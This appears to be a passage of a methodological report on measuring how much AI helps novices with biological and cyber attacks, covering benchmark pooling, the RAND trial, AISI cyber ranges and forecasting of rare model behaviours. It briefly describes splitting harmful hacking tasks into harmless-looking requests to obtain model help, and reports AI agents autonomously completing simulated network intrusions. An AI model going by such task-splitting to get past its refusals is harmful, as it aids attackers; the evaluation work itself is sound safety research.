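The confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is for the average effect, though readers may easily mistake it for the range of effects across benchmarks. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains that a confidence interval shows only how precisely researchers have estimated an average. With enough participants, the interval could become very narrow even if AI helped greatly on one benchmark and not at all on another.

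Statisticians describe that variation by estimating the between-task variance, the variance of the true effects after removing random measurement error. Its square root, t, also determines how far partial pooling moves each estimate. For ratios, analysts calculate t on a logarithmic scale. Chatfield, Marquart-Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses*, recommend converting it back to a factor, eᵗ. About two-thirds of true effects lie within that factor of the average, and about 95% lie within its square.

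They illustrate this with 13 trials of the tuberculosis vaccine BCG. On average the vaccine roughly halved the risk of disease, and the spread factor was 1.75. With an average ratio of 0.5, the true ratios in 95% of settings would range from 0.16 to 1.53. The vaccine would prevent most cases in some places and do nothing, or appear to do harm, in others.

A prediction interval combines this spread with the uncertainty about the average, and gives a range for the true effect in the next study or, here, on the next benchmark. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, call it a useful way to present variation between studies. An approximate formula is

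prediction interval = exp[m ± c × √(t² + s²)]

where m is the logarithm of the average ratio, s is the standard error of m, and c is a multiplier that depends on the number of benchmarks. For eight benchmarks, c is 2.45.

For this study, m is ln 4.16, or 1.43. The confidence interval gives s as (ln 6.87 − ln 2.63) ÷ 3.92, or 0.245. Zhang and colleagues do not report t, so this illustration uses a spread factor of 1.75, as in the vaccine trials. Then t is 0.56, the square root is 0.61, and the interval runs from exp(1.43 − 1.50) to exp(1.43 + 1.50), or about 0.9 to 18.5. The table compares this with a smaller and a larger spread.

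| Spread factor | 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio | Accuracy with AI, starting from 5% | Share of benchmarks with an odds ratio above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.8 to 9.4 | 9% to 33% | Almost none |
| 1.75 | 0.9 to 18.5 | 5% to 49% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 0.4 to 42 | 2% to 69% | 17% |

All three rows have the same average of 4.16. The last column shows the share of settings where the effect passes an important threshold, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* proposes. For dangerous capabilities, that share may be more useful than the average, provided someone has decided how large an effect would be dangerous.

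The largest spread is compatible with the published confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87 only if that interval was calculated without accounting for differences between benchmarks. With eight equally weighted benchmarks, accounting for so much variation would have produced a wider interval. Ignoring such differences is a common mistake in medicine. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* examined 31 Cochrane reviews that had assumed a single common effect and found potentially moderate or large variation in 26 of them.

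Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate the spread well. In another example from Chatfield and colleagues, comparing people with and without eating disorders, even 14 studies gave a confidence interval for t that ran from zero to more than three times the best estimate. They therefore advise reporting a confidence interval for the spread as well. A prediction interval also assumes that the next benchmark resembles the previous ones, and a test of practical attack planning might not resemble them.

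### How the choice of benchmarks sets the pooled number

The pooled figure also depends on how many questions each benchmark contributes. The Virology Capabilities Test supplied about 26% of the study's attempts and long-form virology about 3%. The table below shows log-scale averages of the four odds ratios from the earlier table, using different weights.

| Weights | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|
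| Half on long-form virology, the rest shared equally | 2.7 |
| Equal weights | 5.0 |
| In proportion to the number of attempts | 6.2 |
| Half on the coding task, the rest shared equally | 7.6 |

Nobody's performance differs between these rows. The pooled effect nearly triples because of decisions about what to count.

Similar benchmarks make the problem worse. In this study, three multiple-answer tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting supplied about 62% of the attempts. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) compares tasks to voters, with near-copies of one task giving its subject extra votes. It proposes measuring how similar the tasks are and making similar ones share their weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) similarly argues that overlapping benchmarks provide useful extra measurements but that analysts should limit their combined influence.

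These methods correct for repetition, but they cannot determine which tasks matter most to an attacker. Switching from scores to rankings doesn't solve this either. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), which showed that different subsets of tasks can produce conflicting overall results, describes a method that ranks the systems on each task and averages the ranks. With only two groups, this amounts to counting wins. AI users won on seven of eight benchmarks, but in that count a gain of 1 point counts the same as a gain of 61. It seems better to publish every benchmark's result and show how the total changes under several reasonable weightings.

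### AI without the novice

AI models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, AI alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%, so on either test a novice who copied the model's answers would have done better than the average participant.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that many participants relied on the models too little. Most tried to verify the models' answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. The measured uplift therefore depends partly on how well these novices used AI. Someone who knew when to trust a model, or which model to use, might gain considerably more.

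Some benchmarks were exceptions. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, assisted novices and the average model both scored about 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, assisted novices scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended problems. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so leaked answers may account for part of the lead.

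The comparison with human experts has a similar weakness. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test (28% against 22%). But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices had up to 90 minutes on the same test.

The higher of the two scores on each benchmark, AI alone or AI with a novice, is a better starting point than the novice average for estimating what a capable attacker could get from AI. Even that could be too low, because a skilled user might improve on both. The models also date from mid-2025, and only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

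## The RAND trial of AI help with cyberattacks

In May 2026, RAND published a randomised trial of whether chatbots help people carry out cyberattacks. The uplift was mostly not statistically significant, although on the easiest task novices appeared to gain more than people with technical skills. Four weeks later, RAND reported that newer AI agents had solved every challenge from the trial with very little human help. The pooled result could therefore have misled readers, both because it averaged over levels of skill and because the trial tested a way of using AI that was already going out of date.

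### The design and the results

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial because little was known about how AI affects attackers below expert level. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had chatbot access to leading 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and half had no AI. All participants had eight hours to work on "capture the flag" challenges, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and retrieve a hidden text as proof. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through an entire operation.

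| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 points | 5 points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more. They note that it fits the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, where AI helps weaker workers catch up with stronger ones.

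The speed figures were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret than the completion figures because they cover only people who finished, and AI can change who finishes. If AI helped some slower novices finish, the average time with AI would rise, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured help from models with safeguards, unlike Active Site's laboratory trial, in which the classifiers that block dangerous requests were switched off.

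### Did novices gain more?

An interaction test subtracts one gain from the other and compares the difference with its standard error. Here the difference is 18 − 5 = 13 points.

Suppose, for illustration, that participants were split equally across the two tiers and two arms, with about 39 people in each of the four cells, and that success rates on the easiest chain were near 50%. The real tiers may have been unequal, so the figures below show only the rough scale of the uncertainty.

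| | Estimate, in points | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain for novices | 18 | 11.3 | −4 to 40 | 0.11 |
| Gain for technical participants | 5 | 11.3 | −17 to 27 | 0.66 |
| Average gain | 11.5 | 8.0 | −4 to 27 | 0.15 |
| Difference between the gains | 13 | 16.0 | −18 to 44 | 0.42 |

Chance alone would typically produce a gap of this size. Even if AI helped both tiers by exactly 11.5 points, random error would separate the two estimates by about 13 points on average, with one near 18 and the other near 5.

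The standard error would be smaller if success were rarer. If novices' success rate rose from 10% to 28%, the standard error would be 8.6 points, and their gain would narrowly pass an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level. The difference between the tiers would still be far from significant.

The size of the gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose AI raised novices from 50% to 68% and technical participants from 90% to 95%. The gains would be 18 and 5 points, as in the trial, but the odds of success would have slightly more than doubled in both tiers. Technical participants would have gained fewer points only because most of them could already do the task. Scientifically Sound's *Understanding interaction (subgroup) analysis in randomised studies* (2019) notes that many trials use logistic regression. This method tests for interactions on the odds scale, so two analysts who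 use different scales can disagree about whether the same data show an interaction.

### Why interactions need more data

Suppose N people take part, half of them with AI, and σ is the standard deviation of their individual results. The average gain compares two groups of N/2 people, so its standard error is

√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines the random errors of four groups of N/4 people:

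√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N

So the interaction has twice the standard error of the average gain. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, and therefore detecting an interaction as large as the average gain takes four times the sample. An interaction r times the average gain takes (2/r)² times the sample, so smaller interactions need more people.

Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). The factor of 16 is for an interaction half as large as the average effect, which he considers a reasonable starting point. The first three rows of the table use examples from his 2023 explanation of the same rule. The last column applies to a trial with 80% power to detect the average gain.

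| Gain in each half of the sample, in points | Interaction ÷ average gain | Sample needed, relative to the average gain | Chance of detecting the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 40 | 2 | The same | 80% |
| 10 and 30 | 1 | 4 times | 29% |
| 15 and 25 | 0.5 | 16 times | 10% |
| 18 and 22 | 0.2 | 100 times | 5% |

Simulations in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) gave the same 29% power as the formula for an interaction as large as the overall effect.

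The first row is encouraging for safety testing because a trial that can detect the average uplift can also detect when all of that uplift goes to one half of the participants. Such a trial would miss modest differences between groups.

With the assumed cells and success rates near 50%, a trial would need about 600 people to detect an average gain of 11.5 points with 80% power, and about 1,900 to detect a 13-point difference between tiers. RAND had 157. In a trial of that size, the difference between tiers would have to exceed 31 points to be significant. If the true difference were 13 points, any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 2.4 times the true value. This is the winner's curse, and low power makes it worse. Gelman calculates that at 10% power, significant estimates are on average more than three times the true effect.

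Some researchers skip the interaction test, instead testing each subgroup separately and reporting where the effect was significant. *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (Brookes, Whitley and colleagues, 2001) simulated trials in which the subgroups did not differ at all. The interaction test wrongly found a difference in 5% of these trials, the expected rate. Separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of them, depending mainly on whether the treatment had an overall effect. The error can be this common because a trial with 80% power for the overall effect has only about 50% power in each half of the sample, so about half the time the effect will be significant in one half and not in the other.

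A non-significant interaction test is not evidence that the tiers benefit equally, either. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such tests can give "a false sense of consistency", because trials rarely have the power to detect interactions. RAND's data are consistent both with AI helping novices and technical participants equally and with AI helping novices far more.

Gelman also warns against using interactions to rescue a trial that did not show a main effect. This criticism applies less to RAND than to most, because RAND set out to compare skill tiers and labelled the evidence as limited. But quoting only the 18 points would be the mistake Gelman describes.

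### Who gains most in a hacking contest

Larger datasets on skill exist, but they are not randomised. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a contest. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all participants but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%, which looks as if AI narrowed the skill gap. But SecurityBrief UK reports that, in the same contest, AI multiplied the number of tasks completed in a given time by up to 4.1 among elite teams and up to 1.4 overall.

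So weaker teams gained most on one measure and elite teams on the other. Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation. For both reasons, the contest doesn't settle whether AI helps novices more.

The AI teams' advantage also peaked at medium difficulty. This is to be expected if nearly everyone can solve the easy tasks and hardly anyone can solve the hard ones, however much the AI helps with those in between.

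### Tasks too hard for everyone

RAND's harder chains probably had a floor effect. This occurs when a measure is so difficult that a substantial share of people get the lowest possible score (Wang and Li, 2025, *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*). Their true abilities differ, but their scores don't show it. If AI brings someone from far below the skill needed to just short of it, the person fails with or without AI, and the trial records no uplift.

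A simple model shows how quickly the evidence disappears. Suppose that skill follows a bell curve, that people complete a task if their skill exceeds its difficulty, and that AI adds the same half a standard deviation to everyone's skill in every row below.

| Difficulty, in standard deviations above average skill | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points | Ratio | People needed per arm for 80% power |
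|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 19 | 1.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 15 | 1.9 | 120 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 | 2.9 | 340 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2,500 |

The uplift on the hardest task is almost zero in percentage points. It is largest there as a ratio, but a trial of ordinary size couldn't measure that ratio. With 78 people per arm, as in RAND's trial, there would be a 55% chance that nobody in either arm completed the task.

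In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) tested the standard methods on simulated data of this kind. Floor and ceiling effects prevented the methods from detecting both main effects and interactions. They also biased equivalence tests, which researchers use to support a claim that two groups hardly differ. Wang and Li cite a review in which over 57% of the articles that used t-tests on such data ignored the problem and treated the scores as true values.

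Floor effects are especially dangerous for rule-out claims because they make the results look precise. If none of 78 people with AI completes a chain, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs only from 0 to about 5%. A developer could then write that AI raised success on a serious attack by less than 5 percentage points, which would be true for those participants, with those chatbots, in eight hours. But it would be a poor guide to the next AI model because it doesn't show how close people came to completing one. In the model above, a tool that added three standard deviations instead of half of one would raise success on the hardest task from nearly zero to 50%.

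One remedy is to record partial progress, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory trial. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues broke eight novice-level hacking tasks into smaller steps to examine whether AI models assist with a harmful goal when each request looks harmless. Dividing tasks like this would also let researchers count the steps people complete. But people can complete more steps without completing the attack, so this measure is better for early warning than for estimating harm.

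### Help with getting started

Each of RAND's chains consisted of several questions, so the trial also measured partial progress. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people basic skills and some motivation to continue. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout the chain.

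A modest gain on every question can produce more completed attacks than a large gain on the first question alone, because the success rates of successive steps multiply.

Onboarding uplift could still do a lot of harm by increasing the number of people who try. A trial cannot measure that, since everyone in it has already agreed to take part. RAND recommends that AI developers concentrate on not enabling new would-be attackers, and that future tests target bottleneck tasks, where a small uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Those bottlenecks may be in a different part of the attack chain from the one the early questions cover.

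Part of the pattern could arise because only people who pass one question in a chain reach the next. Suppose 40 of 100 novices pass the first question without AI, and half of those pass the second. With AI, 70 of 100 pass the first. The 40 who would have passed anyway still have a 50% chance on the second, while the other 30 have a 20% chance, so 26 of the 70 pass it. Among people who reach the second question, the success rate falls from 50% to 37%, even though AI made nobody worse. An analyst who compared only those people would conclude that AI helped at the start and did harm later. Counting everyone in each arm correctly shows a gain, with 26 successes with AI against 20 without, but even then the later gains are small and hard to detect.

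### The same challenges with AI agents

An AI agent runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, so a person doesn't have to carry out each step. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They ran it with the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people intervened only when processes stopped responding.

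This included the challenges that almost nobody in the trial had completed in eight hours, with or without a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve them.

The retest is strong evidence of what the agent could do but weaker evidence of what novices could do with it, because researchers ran it with no novices and no control group. They acknowledge that some people would find the software daunting to install, though chatbots can help with that. At least once, a model also used progress that a different model had already made on the target, so not all the times and costs are for fresh attempts. The practice systems were also passive, whereas defenders in a real attack might notice the intruder and respond, possibly with AI of their own.

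RAND also changed both the models and how they were used, so the retest cannot show how much of the improvement came from each. Newer models used as chatbots might have helped the participants much more than the old ones did, or only slightly more.

Other studies have come closer to filling these gaps. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions (2026)* ran autonomous agents in parallel with a live contest between people who had AI assistance, using the same new challenges, which removed the delay between the two tests. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity? (2026)* followed one inexperienced person working with an agent, a combination missing from RAND's two reports, and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contestants, though one person cannot represent novices in general.

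### Which error was larger

If the two tiers were the same size, the average gain on the easiest chain would be 11.5 points, which is 6.5 points below the novices' measured gain. Even this small gap may not be real, since chance could explain the whole difference between the tiers. On the harder chains, the average would be close to each tier's gain, because both gains were near zero.

Testing chatbots instead of agents probably made a much larger difference. If every novice could run an agent as well as RAND's researchers did, success on the harder chains would rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%. If one novice in five could, it would rise by about 20 points, three times the error from averaging. No subgroup analysis of the original trial could have revealed this, because no participant had used such an agent.

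Attackers have since adopted AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen such attacks increase since September, with organisations in several sectors describing attacks that used agent software. The agency said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A trial that counts completed chains in one eight-hour session would miss much of that. AI has also become better at attacking practice targets. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest hacking test, according to Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

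A randomised trial of novices with agents could be small. With 15 people per arm, it would have a 94% chance of a significant result if half of those with agents completed a hard chain and nobody in the control group did.

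## AI agents tested alone on cyber tasks

In RAND's retest, AI agents solved the trial's challenges with almost no human help. A test without participants costs far less than a trial, and researchers can repeat it many times. Attackers can also retry, so an average success rate may understate what they could achieve. An agent that breaks into a practice network in 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten independent attempts.

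The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on short tasks and on whole simulated networks. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's 32-step network attack for the first time. By December, two newer models had beaten a much better-secured network in every run they finished.

### Short tasks and time horizons

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web security and cryptography. For comparisons over time, AISI uses 70 of them, sorted by the experience a person would need:

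| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model gets five attempts at each task, and AISI reports the average success rate for each level. This is more useful than one average over all 70 tasks, because the expert tasks make up only 11% of them and a model that failed them all but solved everything else would still average 89%.

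AISI also converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

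A common way to calculate a time horizon is to fit a curve such as

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (L/H)ᵇ]

where L is the length of the task, H is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then H ÷ 4^(1/b). Two models with the same 50% horizon of four hours would have 80% horizons of one hour if b is 1 and 15 minutes if b is 0.5. The 80% figure suits someone who needs a reliable tool. An attacker who can retry may care more about the length at which the model succeeds 20% of the time, which is 16 hours if b is 1.

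In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which means nearly sixfold growth a year instead of nearly threefold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The February estimate does not depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a roughly similar doubling time of 4.2 months, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024.

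The suite is almost too easy to measure the newest models. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per attempt. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. This is a ceiling effect, the reverse of the floor effect in RAND's harder attack chains. The limit keeps models comparable, but results under it understate what the best ones can do.

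### Whole networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a long chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the agent starts with network access, and nobody defends the network.

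Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three successful runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average.

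AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones and 3 of 10 at Cooling Tower. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37), but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

The earlier version's failure at Cooling Tower was also easy to misread. According to The Decoder, the model got stuck in the ordinary IT systems and never reached the industrial ones, so the test provided no evidence about how well it could attack industrial equipment. Recording partial progress makes such failures easier to interpret. For *The Last Ones*, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. But AISI warns that readers can't tell from where a run stalls whether the model lacked the skill for that step or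 could not sustain a long plan.

The newest results come from a harder range called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
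|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out unfinished runs, which overstates the model's success rate if the model got stuck in those runs, but not if technical faults stopped them.

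AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If the error affected every run, even a hundred successes would not show how the model would have done without it.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each task in a large suite. Another always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest. Both have an average success rate of 10%, but they differ greatly if an attacker can retry. If p is the chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts has the same form as the family-wise error rate:

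1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows the share of tasks that each model would be expected to solve at least once, with a third model in between.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 34% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% on one task in ten, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

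The formula needs a separate p for each task. An analyst who uses the average instead always gets the first row, the highest possible result for that average. The error can be large. Suppose a model solves 88% of tasks on the first attempt but only 99% within four attempts, because a few tasks are much harder than the rest. Putting 88% into the formula gives 99.98%, or about one unsolved task in 5,000, when the true figure is one in 100.

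Attempts are independent if each starts afresh on an unchanged target and only the model's random choices differ. These conditions are realistic in a laboratory but often not in an attack. Later attempts may be less likely to work if defenders notice the first one and fix the weakness, or more likely to work if the agent keeps notes and learns from its failures. Retrying helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt succeeded. That is usually easy in hacking, because the agent either gets the data or doesn't, but a novice with ten plans for a biology experiment may not know which one is right.

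The number of attempts an attacker can afford depends on the price of each run. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download. For $85, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model 71 times. If each run had a 2% chance of success, the attacker would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, but if the chance per run were zero, the extra runs would not help. These two cases would be hard to distinguish with ten test runs, because a model with a 2% chance fails all ten 82% of the time.

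### Four summaries of one model

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes all four of the usual ways to summarise such results:

| Summary | Result for GPT-6 Astra | Question it answers | How it can overstate danger | How it can understate danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 59% on ten long attack scenarios | How often does one attempt work? | Most of the tasks are easy | Attackers can retry, or choose the targets where the model does best |
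| Success within k attempts | 9 of the 10 scenarios solved at least once | What could a persistent attacker do? | Failed attempts would alert defenders | Real attackers can afford more attempts |
| Hardest task solved | Some "Hard" challenges, no "Elite" ones | How far does the model's ability reach? | One lucky success sets the result | The test has few hard tasks or allows few attempts |
| Success by type of skill | 100% in two skills, 52% in evasion | What is the model good and bad at? | An attack also needs the model's weaker skills | Attackers can get the missing skill elsewhere |

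The hardest task solved is the least stable of these summaries because a single success can change it. A model with a 5% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts at Elite challenges would fail all ten about 60% of the time.

Results by difficulty level also depend on how the tasks were ranked. The Elite level is from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware that Irregular grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

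| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all three lower levels. People's predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to these models' performance. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets", yet the model solved Zero Energy, which AISI had built to be well secured, in every run that finished. The results do not contradict each other because the targets differ, but someone who read only one of them would misjudge the extent of the model's abilities.

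The averages hide a weakness in evasion, or avoiding detection. Between the two models, mean success on the long scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, but success at evasion only rose from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra's success rates on the three skills average 84%, but an attack that required one task of each kind would succeed only 52% of the time if the results were independent. AISI's ranges would not expose this weakness because nobody is trying to detect the agent, so their completion rates may overstate the danger to organisations with good monitoring, though many organisations don't have it.

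### What developers report

Developers summarise their own cyber tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. The system card for Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, has a separate chapter on cyber, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model but that Fable has stronger safeguards. Refusals could therefore lower Fable's scores.

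In the card for the previous versions, 5.1, Anthropic called their overall cyber capabilities the strongest of any model it had released. It named four benchmarks on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5. Such comparisons show progress but not which tasks a model can do. Anthropic was more specific in the card for Opus 5, writing that the model had improved at finding software flaws but was substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

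Anthropic summarizes results on ExploitBench, which covers 41 known software flaws, in three ways: the highest level of success in three trials, the average across all trials, and the number of flaws for which a model reached each level. For CyberGym, it gave a single average for first attempts at 1,507 tasks, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Mythos Preview's card.

The same card shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's success rate. Anthropic tested models on flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, then recalculated the results without the two easiest flaws. *Firefox 147*, another summary of the card, reports that Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 15.2% to 7.6%, while Mythos Preview's barely changed, from 84% to 85.2%. The definition of success mattered even more. Excluding partial successes lowered Mythos Preview's rate on the remaining flaws from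 85.2% to 4.4%.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to noze's article, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored only 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months. Models may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Scores on the original benchmark no longer distinguish strong models, and an average of the two scores would mostly reflect how many old flaws the test included.

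OpenAI reported at launch that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in its safety policy, and Constantin reports that AISI considers its own results consistent with that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach the threshold by developing working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Meeting that criterion depends on how many systems are vulnerable, which cannot be determined from repeated success on one simulated network.

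These summaries group results by benchmark, level or skill. A list of the number of attempts and successes for each task would be better, because readers could calculate all four summaries from it. Developers could publish these counts under anonymous task numbers. They have a good reason not to describe the tasks, since some involve unfixed flaws, and Irregular withheld technical details for that reason.

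### Forecasting the worst case from a small test

Even a full list of results covers only the tasks someone tested. A safety test may contain a thousand queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a sample of queries to forecast the worst result among a much larger number. The paper applies it mainly to requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, which a model usually refuses but may occasionally answer.

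They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow an approximate straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

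The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have at least 1%. On a straight line, −ln p then shrinks by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Forecast elicitation probability |
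|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

The method can also forecast the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour when each query gets one response. It uses the formula for repeated attempts but gives each query its own p, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63%. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce the behaviour.

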